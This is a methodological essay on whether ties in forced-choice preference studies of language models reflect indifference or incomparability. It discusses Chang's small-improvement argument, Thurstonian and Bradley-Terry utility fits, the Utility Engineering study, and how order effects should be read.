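# Telling incomparability from indifference in the preferences elicited from language models

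## Indifference, incomparability and the small-improvement test

Researchers who want to know what a language model values often show it two outcomes and ask which it would rather see. They repeat this for many pairs and build a ranking from the answers. Some pairs have no clear winner, because the model's choice varies between runs or flips when the two options swap places. Researchers usually interpret this as indifference, meaning that the model values both outcomes equally, but an agent can also fail to rank two things without valuing them equally. Philosophers and decision theorists have discussed this difference since the 1950s. To test for it, they make one option slightly better and see whether that settles the choice.

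### One relation, four possibilities

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes a student who has to choose between becoming a corporate lawyer and becoming a philosopher, and asks the reader to fill in the details of both careers until neither looks better than the other. A is the legal career, B is the philosophical one, and A+ is A with $1,000 added to the salary.

Everything that follows can be defined from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. For any pair, A ≽ B and B ≽ A can each hold or not, which gives four possible cases.

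| A ≽ B? | B ≽ A? | Name of the case | The student |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference, A ≻ B | ranks law above philosophy |
| no | yes | strict preference, B ≻ A | ranks philosophy above law |
| yes | yes | indifference, A ~ B | values the two careers exactly equally |
| no | no | incomparability, or a preferential gap | ranks neither above the other and does not value them equally |

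Completeness is the assumption that for every pair, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both, so the last row is always empty. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the traditional axiom as permitting indifference but no failure to rank. Transitivity is the assumption that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Standard decision theory assumes both. Completeness is a claim about the ranking behind an agent's answers, and an agent with many gaps in its ranking can still answer every question.

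Gaps in an agent's preferences can come from a definite rule, without confusion or randomness. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a common construction in which an agent looks at the options from two points of view and ranks one option at least as high as another only when both points of view agree. Suppose the student scores careers for income and interest, and the legal career gets 8 and 4 while the philosophical one gets 3 and 9. Law wins on income and philosophy wins on interest, so neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. Raising the legal career's income score to 8.1 makes it better than it was, but the student's rule still doesn't rank the pair.

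### Why a small improvement separates a tie from a gap

A tie behaves differently. Suppose that A ~ B and that A+ ≻ A.

1. A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so by transitivity A+ ≽ B.
2. Suppose B ≽ A+ were also true. Then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So B ≽ A+ is false.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together are the definition of A+ ≻ B.

If the student values the two careers equally, then, another $1,000 must make her prefer law. This gives a test. If she prefers A+ to A but not to B, she does not value A and B equally. If she also has no strict preference between A and B, only the last row of the table fits. Decision theorists call the improvement a "sweetening" and say that a gap can be "insensitive" to it.

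If improving one option slightly doesn't settle the choice, that is evidence against a tie. If it does settle the choice, the options may have been tied, or they may have been incomparable and the improvement large enough to make one better. For example, a student who finds the two careers incomparable might still have no preference when one offers an extra $1,000, but choose it when it offers an extra $100,000. A test that uses large improvements will therefore miss some cases of incomparability.

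It helps to picture the legal career sliding along a scale of salaries while the philosophical one stays put. At most one point on that scale can be tied with philosophy: if two different salaries were both tied with it, transitivity would make them tied with each other, and the student prefers more money to less. A gap can cover a whole stretch of the scale. Chang uses the same picture for a version of the argument that needs no verdict about any particular pair. At some very high salary the legal career is better than the philosophical one, and at some very low salary it is worse. She finds it plausible that a single dollar can never take it from worse to better. So somewhere in between lies a legal career that is neither. If that career were exactly as good as the philosophical one, fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two versions are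 only a dollar apart. (The resemblance to the old puzzle about how many hairs make a man bald is obvious, and one family of objections says that these cases are simply vague.)

The test is informative only if two conditions hold. First, the sweetening must be an improvement by the agent's own standards. Chang's later article *Hard Choices* (2017) gives the example of someone who finds that apple pie tastes neither better nor worse than lemon sorbet, adds a dollop of whipped cream to the pie, and still finds neither better. If the cream makes too little difference for the eater to be sure that the pie has improved, Chang advises adding more, such as two dollops and some cinnamon, until there is no doubt.

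The comparisons must also all be made in the same respect, which Chang calls the "covering consideration". The careers are compared *as careers*, and the desserts by *taste to the eater right now*. If an extra $1,000 improved the job only in a respect irrelevant to the original comparison, its failure to settle that comparison would not be evidence of incomparability.

The proof depends on transitivity, as Raleigh shows in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. Suppose we keep the same three observations (the student has no strict preference between A and B, prefers A+ to A, and does not prefer A+ to B) but assume completeness instead of transitivity. Completeness then implies that she is indifferent between A and B (A ~ B). If her preferences were transitive, she would therefore prefer A+ to B, and she does not. The observations show that completeness and transitivity cannot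 both hold, but not which one fails. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* from the principle that equally good things can stand in for each other in any comparison. This does not settle the question because, as Raleigh points out, the principle already entails the part of transitivity that the proof uses.

Raleigh criticizes the philosophical use of the argument as a reason to think that rational people may have incomplete preferences. The criticism also matters to someone who only wants to describe an agent, because a failed sweetening shows a gap in the agent's preferences only if they are otherwise transitive, which has to be checked separately.

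### Where the argument comes from, and what parity adds

The idea predates its name. According to *Hard Choices*, the statistician Leonard Savage used related premises in 1954 as a behavioural test for telling preference from indifference, without considering incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* adds a version that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa gave the idea its modern form in 1974, in a passage that Raleigh quotes. De Sousa imagines a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so by the axioms she should prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. De Sousa concludes that she never valued the money and her virtue equally, and that it is better to call them "incomparable".

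Joseph Raz made the argument in 1986 using the example of careers in law and music, and applied it to which option is actually better rather than which one people prefer. Chang named it the "Small-Improvement Argument" in 2002 and called it the strongest existing argument for incomparability.

Chang then disputed what the small-improvement test proves. Most writers assume that two things are comparable only if one is better than, worse than or as good as the other. Chang thinks there is a fourth way of being comparable, which she calls being "on a par". For example, Mozart seems neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they do not seem equally creative either. Chang's argument uses an imagined line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, running from Michelangelo down to someone very bad. Mozart is plainly comparable with the bad sculptor. Chang holds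 that a small difference in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability, so, working back up the line, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Boot rejects this and agrees with Raz that the small improvement supports incomparability, with no need for a fourth relation.

The dispute matters for the theory of rational choice, because Chang thinks we can rationally justify a choice between things on a par but not between things that are truly incomparable. It matters much less for interpreting choice data, because in both cases a small improvement to one option does not create a preference for it. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two, and both count as gaps under the definitions in the table.

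### Why one choice reveals neither state

Two students must choose between the original pair of careers. One is indifferent between them, and the other has a gap in her preferences. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) discusses the economist Amartya Sen's point about the urgency of choice, which is that an agent often has to decide before it has ranked all the alternatives, and sometimes without ever ranking them. The student with a gap has no best option, if "best" means ranked at least as high as every other option. But Sen's theory of "maximization", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, requires only that she choose an option that no other option beats, so she may take either career. The indifferent student may also take either. Because both states permit the same answers, an observer who sees one of the students choose law can't tell which state she is in, or even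 rule out that she prefers law.

Repeating the question does not fix this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* derives the prediction that each answer label should receive half of the choice probability when a model is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards the one listed first. That is correct, but a model with a gap in its preferences would produce the same even split if it picked at random. Either kind of model might instead always take the first option it reads, or the shorter one, and the lopsided result would look like a strict preference. The split depends on how the model chooses when it has no strict preference, so it provides very little evidence about whether the model is indifferent or has a gap.

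The pattern of answers to three questions separates indifference from incomparability. The pattern shown here assumes noise-free agents and a sweetening too small to make incomparable options comparable.

| Question | Indifferent between A and B | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | may choose either | may choose either |
| A+ or A? | chooses A+ | chooses A+ |
| A+ or B? | chooses A+ | may choose either |

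The two columns differ only in the last row. Even there, a single choice of A+ is compatible with both, so evidence against a tie requires repeated answers or a choice of B.

This section assumes that a preference is distinct from a choice. Raleigh notes that economists often equate the two, while other writers take a preference to be a hypothetical choice or a mental state that causes and explains choices. If preferring A just means picking A, a forced choice leaves no room for incomparability, because the agent always picks something. Cailloux and Destercke take nearly the opposite view, defining a preference as an intuitive attraction that stays stable over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of context. On this definition, any instability in the answers counts against completeness. They admit that instability may not be enough to show incompleteness, since people who face the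 same two options repeatedly vary their choices, as the psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969. A complete ranking with some random fluctuation would look the same, so unstable answers alone don't show whether an agent finds two options incomparable or is indifferent between them.

### What depends on the difference

A utility function gives each option a single number, and the agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when A's number is at least as large. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so no single utility function can represent an agent with gaps. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object on this ground to the reward and utility functions common in AI research, and list alternatives that can express a gap, such as giving each option several numbers or an interval. A familiar argument holds that sufficiently advanced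 agents will come to maximize expected utility, because any agent that does not will pursue dominated strategies, meaning courses of action that leave it worse off than another it could have taken. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any of the theorems cited for this claim states it; the best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, lists completeness among its axioms. Gaps do raise a real worry, because someone with them might swap a musical career for a slightly worse legal one, swap that for a slightly worse musical one, and then pay to get the first career back, with every step looking reasonable at the time. The philosopher John Broome replies that this is puzzling only if she endorses all those decisions at once. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) even counts gaps among the requirements for a safe system.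 Whether today's models have gaps is an empirical question, and a study that scores every unsettled pair as a tie assumes that they don't.

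## What a forced-choice study records and what becomes of ties

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and concluded that the larger models have coherent values that a utility function describes well. It is the most cited study of its kind, and several later ones reuse its procedure. When a model shows no clear preference between two outcomes, no step of that procedure checks whether the model is indifferent between them or finds them incomparable. The researchers calculate how often the model chooses each outcome in a pair, use these shares to fit a number to each outcome, and treat a share near one half as a sign that the two outcomes have nearly the same value.

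### From a prompt to a share

The outcomes are 500 short texts, each describing a possible state of the world. Some are about the model ("You receive a kayak"), while in others global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. The main text reports 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, but the appendix lists 33 as used for most experiments. For each pair of outcomes x and y that they select, the researchers do the following.

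1. They label x "Option A" and y "Option B", ask the model which implied state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only "A" or "B".
2. They send this prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, a setting at which the model draws each answer at random from its own unadjusted probabilities.
3. They swap the two outcomes, so that y becomes Option A, and ask ten more times.
4. They count how many of the 20 answers picked x, whichever letter it had, and divide by 20.

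The analysis uses the result of step 4, a single number such as 0.7, which doesn't show which answers came from which order. Mazeika and colleagues pool the orders deliberately because they think a model that sticks to one letter is expressing indifference. The number also can't show whether the model would have given a different kind of answer if allowed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that forced choices often hide uncertainty or indifference that models express when the prompt offers neutral options.

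Twenty answers give a rough estimate. If a model picks each outcome with a probability of one half, its answers will split 10–10 only about 18% of the time, and about 12% of the time one outcome will be picked at least 14 times. In the later version of the paper, for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Mazeika and colleagues report that taking more samples barely changes the fitted utilities. That is plausible, since each utility draws on many pairs and the errors partly cancel. A single pair doesn't benefit from this averaging, so finding out whether it is unsettled requires far more than 20 answers.

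### Fitting a number to each outcome

The next step uses a random utility model, which gives every outcome a number plus some noise. *Utility Engineering* uses a Thurstonian version, named after L. L. Thurstone. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) cites his 1927 "law of comparative judgment" as the basis of the method. In this model, an outcome's value to the agent fluctuates around a stable average. For each choice, the agent draws a value for each option and picks the option with the higher value.

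Formally, the value of an outcome o is a random variable U(o) with a normal distribution, whose mean is μ(o) and whose variance is σ²(o). The draws for different outcomes are independent, so the difference U(x) − U(y) is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The agent picks x when this difference is positive, which gives

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

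P(x ≻ y) is the probability that the model picks x over y. The numerator is the difference between the two average values, and the denominator is the typical size of the noise in the comparison. Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, turns this ratio into a probability. Φ(0) = 0.5, and Φ rises as its input rises.

Suppose a horse has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a kayak has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The numerator is 0.6 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the predicted probability of choosing the horse is Φ(0.6), or about 73%. That is 14 or 15 of 20 answers.

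A model fitted to 500 outcomes has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The fitting program adjusts them to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed shares. Changing the temperature hardly affected the fitted means in the two models that Mazeika and colleagues checked, with correlations above 0.99 between settings.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version of this method, with 500 concepts and 12,500 comparisons. It reads the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of counting samples, and it fixes σ at 1 for every item. The denominator is therefore always √2, and only the means have to be estimated.

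### Why the output has no room for a gap

Early in their paper, Mazeika and colleagues say that an agent "might not decide for every pair of outcomes", and that this would leave "preferential gaps", or missing edges in the graph of its preferences. But the model they then fit cannot represent a missing edge.

Each outcome gets a single mean, so for any two outcomes, either one mean is larger or they are equal. If μ(x) is larger, the fit predicts that the model picks x more than half of the time, which counts as x ≻ y. If μ(y) is larger, the result counts as y ≻ x, and if the means are equal, the predicted probability is exactly one half, which counts as x ~ y. No result represents incomparability. The fitted ranking is complete whatever the model answered, and it is transitive because the order of real numbers is transitive. It even covers pairs that the model was never shown, since the standard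 procedure asks about only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, or 7%. Completeness is therefore an assumption of the method, and the data can only show how well such a ranking predicts the model's answers.

The variances can represent a gap up to a point, since a large σ pushes an outcome's choice probabilities towards one half. Suppose the student with a gap between law (A) and philosophy (B) picks at random whenever B is paired with A or the better-paid A+. No Thurstonian model can match this exactly, because probabilities of one half would require A and A+ both to have the same mean as B, and then she would not favour A+ over A. But a model can come close if A has a mean of −0.5, A+ a mean of 0.5 and B a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 5. It then predicts that she picks A+ over A 99% of the time, A over B 46% of the time, and A+ over B 54% of the time.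 With 20 answers per pair, nobody could distinguish this pattern from a gap.

The trick fails once the philosophical career also gets a raise, because a gap belongs to a pair of outcomes and the model can only assign a variance to each outcome separately. B's value now fluctuates so much that the model can predict a clear preference for the better-paid version of B over B only by giving that version a very high mean. It must then also predict a clear preference for that version over the legal career, which the student does not have.

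Fixing all the variances at the same value removes even this flexibility. If the model predicts 46% for A over B and 54% for A+ over B, it has to predict only 58% for A+ over A, even though the student picks A+ every time. A poor fit on such triples would be a warning sign, but a researcher will see it only if the list of outcomes includes both an outcome and a slightly improved version of it.

Some measures with "completeness" in their name measure something other than whether a model's preferences are complete. For example, the "completeness index" in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* is the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on the menu. A model that found every two options incomparable would still get a perfect score if it always replied "A" or "B".

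### Four models that produce the same tie

The example below applies the procedure to four imaginary models that have to choose between a kayak and a horse. The kayak is Option A in half of the 20 prompts and Option B in the other half.

| Model | Picks the kayak when it is A | Picks the kayak when it is B | Kayak against horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values both equally and flips a coin | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10–10 |
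| Has a gap between them and flips a coin | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10–10 |
| Always replies "A" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10–10 |
| Prefers the kayak when it considers upkeep and the horse when it considers company, each in half of the runs | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10–10 |

The counts in the first, second and fourth rows are averages, and real counts would vary around them, but the model that always replies "A" gives exactly 10–10 every time.

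A fit to this pair alone gives μ(kayak) = μ(horse) for all four models, because only equal means give a probability of one half. In a full study, other comparisons also affect the two means, but a 10–10 split pulls them together equally strongly for all four models. The researcher reads this as indifference, which is certain to be correct only for the first model. The second has a gap. The third may be indifferent, may have a gap, or may not have processed the options at all. The fourth has a strict preference in every run and looks tied only when the runs are averaged.

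Keeping the answers separate by order would expose the model that always replies "A". It would not help with the other three.

### What researchers do with a fitted tie

A fitted tie can become a finding of its own. Mazeika and colleagues use their utilities to work out exchange rates between goods, such as lives saved in different countries. For each good X they ask about several quantities N and fit the curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each good. To find how many units of X are worth M units of Y, they look for the quantity at which the two curves have the same height:

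a_X·ln(N) + b_X = a_Y·ln(M) + b_Y.

As long as a_X is not zero, this equation has exactly one solution. Solving it gives the much-quoted result that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

An exchange rate implies indifference, since it is the quantity at which the model values both sides equally. But a gap can cover a range of quantities, as it did with the student's salary. Suppose a model clearly prefers one Japanese life to 2 American lives and clearly prefers 50 American lives to one Japanese life, but ranks neither side above the other for any number in between. The equation would still return a single number, probably within that range, and the result would not show how wide the range was. Mazeika and colleagues drop goods whose utilities stray too far from the curve, but a gap need not produce a bad fit. In the conference version,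 they present the ability to "quantify trade-offs across otherwise incomparable domains" as an advantage of utilities. Utilities can do this, but the calculation would also produce a trade-off for a model that has none.

The study of time preferences has the same feature. The model chooses between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum in n months, and the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to its choices as the later sum grows. They call the sum at which the curve crosses 50% the "indifference point". The slope of the curve around that point also contains some information, because a model with a wide gap would produce a shallow crossing if it picked at random inside the gap, although plain noise would do the same. A study that reports only the crossing point discards this information, so the slope is worth publishing too.

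### Which pairs the model is asked about

Asking about all 124,750 pairs would take nearly 2.5 million answers per model, so Mazeika and colleagues choose the pairs adaptively. Their algorithm starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears twice, and fits the Thurstonian model to the answers. It then selects unused pairs whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have been in few comparisons so far. It draws a random batch from these pairs, collects the language model's answers and fits the Thurstonian model again.

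Both versions of the paper describe this algorithm in the same terms, and the conference version adds the default settings. A pair qualifies if it is in the lowest 10% for distance and the lowest 20% for earlier comparisons, and a batch contains 500 pairs. If too few pairs qualify, the algorithm loosens the limits and finally fills the batch with random pairs. With 500 outcomes, there are 17 rounds after the first.

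The rule makes sense if the aim is a good ranking from few comparisons. A model will almost certainly prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, so the researcher learns little by asking, while the order of two outcomes with similar means is still uncertain. For someone interested in gaps, the rule has three consequences.

The pairs in the fitting data are closer together than pairs drawn at random, so the share of them that are unsettled will overstate the share among all possible pairs.

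The algorithm also never returns to a pair after collecting its 20 answers. "More queries for close pairs" means querying more *different* pairs from the same part of the ranking, with 20 answers each. If a pair comes out at 11–9, the algorithm collects no further answers that could help show whether that was a slight preference or luck.

The last effect comes from how the algorithm chooses comparisons. Suppose an outcome is incomparable with everything in the middle third of the ranking. Its answers against that third are split evenly, so the fit will place it near the centre. The algorithm then favours comparing it with outcomes near the centre, and those answers are split too, just as they would be if it were tied with its neighbours. Comparisons near the edges of the middle third would distinguish the two cases, because a tied outcome should clearly win or lose there and an incomparable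 one should not, but the algorithm makes fewer of them.

An optional last step adds "pseudolabels". If the fitted model is confident enough about a pair that the researchers haven't asked about, they can add its prediction to the data as though the language model had given that answer, then fit the model again. This step is unsuitable for finding missing preferences, because it fills them in with predictions.

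### How accuracy treats a near-even split

Mazeika and colleagues test how well the utilities describe a model by checking their predictions on pairs kept out of the fit. The conference version specifies that these test pairs are always a random sample, so the preference for close pairs does not affect the score. In both versions, the researchers first turn the shares into "hard labels". A share above one half becomes "prefers x", and a share below one half becomes "prefers y". A prediction is correct if it matches the label.

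Under this rule an 11–9 split counts as much as a 20–0 split, so a nearly even pair still gets a winner. Neither version states which label an exact 10–10 split receives. If the model is equally likely to pick either outcome, chance determines the label, and the utilities will match it about half the time, however good they are.

The accuracy therefore puts an upper limit on the share of test pairs that are unsettled. Suppose the utilities are right about every settled pair, and a fraction g of the test pairs are unsettled and scored at chance. The accuracy is then 1 − g/2. GPT-4o reaches 92.0% in the conference version, which corresponds to g = 16% under these assumptions. If the utilities also get some settled pairs wrong, the same accuracy implies a smaller g.

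An agent that certainly has gaps in its preferences could reach the same figure. Suppose an agent follows the rule from Cailloux and Destercke, ranking two options only when two points of view agree, and flips a coin when they don't. If the two points of view agree on 84% of pairs, the other 16% are gaps. A utility function that adds up the scores from both points of view will correctly predict all of the 84% and half of the rest, for a total of 92%.

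The conference version compares GPT-4o with an artificial model that answers "A" or "B" at random. Utilities fitted to the random model reach 50.3% accuracy. That model's average confidence, the mean share of answers that go to the more popular outcome in each pair, is 58.7%, against 90.3% for GPT-4o. The random model's figure is above 50% only because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly; the expected value is 58.8%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that good fits distinguish coherent values from noise. The comparison shows that GPT-4o doesn't answer every pair at random, but neither would an agent with gaps in its preferences. A baseline that ranks most pairs and flips a coin for the rest would have been more informative.

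*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later requires the same kind of accuracy, checking that each of its 28 fitted rankings predicts more than 85% of held-out choices. That threshold would allow up to 30% of pairs to be unsettled. This matters less for the paper's main experiment, which compares outcomes from the top third of a ranking with outcomes from the bottom third, where unsettled pairs should be rare.

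A researcher could avoid hard labels by scoring the predicted probabilities directly. A prediction of 50% for a pair that splits 10–10 would then correctly count as a success, but the score would be the same whether the split reflected a tie or a gap.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The common alternative to a Thurstonian fit is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option i a single score θ_i, and the probability of choosing i over j is

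P(i ≻ j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j).

This probability depends only on the difference θ_i − θ_j. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The curve has nearly the same shape as Φ, and the model is easy to fit because it has no separate variances to estimate. As before, the model is complete by construction because any two scores are either equal or unequal. Some versions add a parameter for ties, but they need data in which the language model was free to answer "equal".

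Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, extend the model in two ways that correspond to rows of the kayak table. The first extension is for models that refuse to choose, or that say they are picking at random. With probability α the choice is a fair coin flip, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so that

P(i ≻ j) = α/2 + (1 − α) · e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j).

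If α is 0.2, even the best option beats the worst only 90% of the time. But α applies equally to every pair in a ranking, so it can't distinguish pairs that are gaps from pairs that aren't.

The second extension is for a model whose answers depend on context. Chawla and colleagues assume that a language model contains several complete rankings and that, for each answer, it selects one with a fixed probability and chooses according to that ranking's scores. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair from four sets of 50 items, in both orders and four wordings. When asked which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of rankings can produce this cycle, but a single list of scores cannot.

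They also test a broader rule. If every option has one score and the noise has the same distribution for all of them, then someone who picks i over j and j over k at least half of the time must pick i over k at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this rule more often than chance allows in nearly every case, and Chawla and colleagues take this as evidence against the approach of *Utility Engineering* as well. That goes slightly too far, because the fit in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance and can therefore break the rule without any mixture. The fit still could not reproduce the circle of athlete, executive and old woman, because it predicts that one outcome is chosen over another more than half of the time only if its mean is higher.

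The estimated number of rankings varies widely between models. For the car dilemmas, it is 1 for Gemma 4 31B, about 2 for the older Gemma 3 12B and nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although the method recovers five rankings less reliably than four. A mixture of rankings can explain a near-even split as a disagreement between strict preferences. But each ranking in the mixture is complete, so the mixture, like a single ranking, cannot represent two options as incomparable.

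In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. To deal with models that always reply "A", they use Bradley-Terry scores and add a term for position bias to the difference between the two tasks' scores. The bias matters most when the scores are close. With a bias of 3 towards the first option, a model picks the first of two tasks with equal scores 95% of the time, but it picks the second 99% of the time if that task scores 8 points higher. Several models had a large bias, which this method keeps out of the scores. Wang and colleagues call a choice probability of one half "indifference", and they measure the strength of a model's preferences by how far its fitted probabilities lie from one half on average. A model that picks the first task whenever it has no preference gets equal scores for the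 two tasks, whether it values them equally or cannot rank them.

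## Reading answers that depend on the order of the options

The model in the kayak example that always replies "A" shows an order effect, meaning that it picks a different outcome when the two outcomes swap places. Mazeika and colleagues conclude in an appendix that models use a fixed letter in this way to express indifference. Their results show that the model has no robust choice between the two outcomes, but not that it values them equally.

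### The case for reading a fixed letter as indifference

The appendix covers pairs on which a model has low confidence. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues define these as pairs where the more popular outcome gets less than 70% of the pooled answers. They plot five randomly chosen such pairs for GPT-4o and five for Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with an average for each model. GPT-4o often leans towards "A", while Claude strongly favours "B", and each model tends to lean the same way on all of these pairs. Order effects become rare as models get larger, but these two models still show them.

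How the pairs were selected explains part of this. If a model always gives the same letter, the pooled share is 50%, so the pair counts as low-confidence. But a pair on which the model chooses at random with equal odds would usually qualify too, and the plots show that both models' answers are often more regular than that.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model forced to answer "A" or "B" may default to one letter when it has no preference. They test this by fitting utilities with and without averaging over the two orders of the options, then comparing how well each fit predicts held-out pairs. Averaging gives markedly better predictions across a wide range of models, which they call strong evidence that order effects are "a learned mechanism for indicating neutrality". In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and $3,000 and answers "A" in both orders.

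### Why averaging improves the fit in any case

A model might rank 70% of pairs the same way in either order and answer "A" to the other 30%. If a researcher shows each pair in only one order, every pair in the 30% counts as a unanimous win for the outcome listed first. The fitting program can fit these wins only by moving the outcomes' means apart, which worsens its predictions for other pairs. Averaging over both orders turns the unanimous wins into even splits, which no longer shift the means in arbitrary directions, so the predictions for the 70% improve.

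Averaging over both orders also reveals weak leanings. Suppose a model picks the kayak 10 times out of 10 when it comes first and 3 times out of 10 when it comes second. In a study with only one order, the model would seem to prefer whichever outcome the researcher put first. Pooling both orders gives 13–7 for the kayak, which utilities have some chance of predicting.

Neither improvement depends on why the model kept giving the same letter. The counts would be the same whether the 30% were ties, gaps or pairs where the layout of the prompt decided the answer, so we should expect averaging to help in each case. The size of the improvement might differ, because ties and gaps could affect the rest of the ranking differently, but Mazeika and colleagues make no prediction about size that would distinguish them.

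The high accuracy after averaging shows that these models have a stable ranking of many pairs, though order effects partly hide that ranking. If the layout had decided every answer, averaging would have left only even splits, and accuracy would have been close to 50%.

The conference version adds that order effects don't make preferences unsuitable for utility modelling, and that the "sole factor of importance" is whether accuracy is high after averaging. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether utilities predict a model's choices, but it doesn't show whether the unsettled pairs reflect indifference or incomparability.

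### A constant bias would look the same

Calling the fixed letter a "strategy" suggests that the model finds it has no preference and then uses the letter to express this. A constant bias towards one position would produce the same answers without that step. Suppose a model behaves as if the first option had 2 extra points on the Bradley-Terry scale. When two options score less than 2 points apart, the model favours whichever comes first. Its order effects would all go the same way and affect only close pairs, and averaging over the two orders would improve the fit, which is what Mazeika and colleagues found.

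If this is what happens, the bias hides what most researchers would call a strict preference in some of the pairs with a fixed letter, so those pairs are neither ties nor gaps. Without the bias, a lead of just under 2 points would make the model choose the better outcome about 88% of the time.

Other work also finds that order matters most when the options are close. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measures how often shuffling the options changes an open-weight model's answer. The researchers also ask the model about each option separately, so that order can't affect its ranking. Shuffling mostly changes which option the model picks from the few it ranks highest in these separate questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which tests twelve models on choices between investment portfolios, finds that changing the presentation affects the strength of a model's preferences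 more than their ranking, and that the effect is visible only near indifference.

Order effects also appear on questions that aren't about what a model values. *PerSo* (2026), a study of social intelligence, asks 15 models to choose between two persuaders, presented in random order, and compares their choices with a reference answer. Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 choose the second persuader between 60% and 65.5% of the time. These models may be unsure which answer is correct, but valuing two outcomes equally can't explain the effect, because they aren't asked which outcome they value more.

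A better test of the indifference reading starts with a pair that is certain to be a tie. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* includes one, in which "A" and "B" are labels for the same portfolio. Its "reflexivity index" for such a pair is

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two answers. The index is 1 if both labels are equally likely and 0 if the model always gives the same one. A model with the 2-point bias would answer "A" 88% of the time and score 0.24. Reflexivity is one of the two weakest results among the six properties that the study tests, so models do give lopsided answers when the options are identical.

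This shows that a tie can produce a preference for one letter, which supports half of what Mazeika and colleagues claim. They also claim that a fixed letter indicates a tie. To support that, they would have to show that gaps produce a different pattern, and the appendix doesn't include that comparison.

### The authors' reply to a critic

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that a person facing one of these questions might think its premise flawed, or might prefer doing nothing to either option, and would then pick one only because they had to. One of the authors replied that people who are indifferent also have to pick, and may always pick "A" or choose at random. The author wrote that random utility models correctly capture this as indifference, "so there's no issue here".

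Forced answers don't necessarily distort the ranking. If someone picks the option labeled "A" in both orders for no reason, the two answers cancel out and create no false strict preference. An arbitrary answer about one pair also doesn't mean that the person has no real preferences about other pairs.

But the reply assumes that the person is indifferent, and the person the critic describes may not be. Someone who rejects the question or can't rank the two options could also tick "A" every time. A random utility model will return a tie for this person too, so a tie can't show that the person was indifferent.

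*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* applies a similar rule to invalid answers. It pools both orders, and when its program can't parse an answer, it counts half a vote for each outcome. If a model replies that it can't compare the two outcomes, that reply therefore moves the pair towards a tie. The rule thus discards what may be the most direct evidence of incomparability that a forced-choice study collects.

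### How common order effects are

The simplest measure is the share of answers that go to the first option. In *PerSo*, this share is fairly balanced for 12 of the 15 models, which choose the first persuader between 45% and 58% of the time. The share measures only the net effect of order, so a model that always picks the first option on some pairs and always picks the second on others could still score exactly 50%.

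The share of second-option choices gives a lower limit on the fraction of pairs that position decides. If researchers randomize the order, a model that attends only to content will choose each position about half the time. If a model instead always takes the second option on a fraction q of the pairs and decides the rest by content, it will choose the second option with frequency q + (1 − q)/2. This frequency is 65.5% for the most biased model in *PerSo*, which gives q = 31%, so position decides at least about 31% of its pairs, apart from sampling error.

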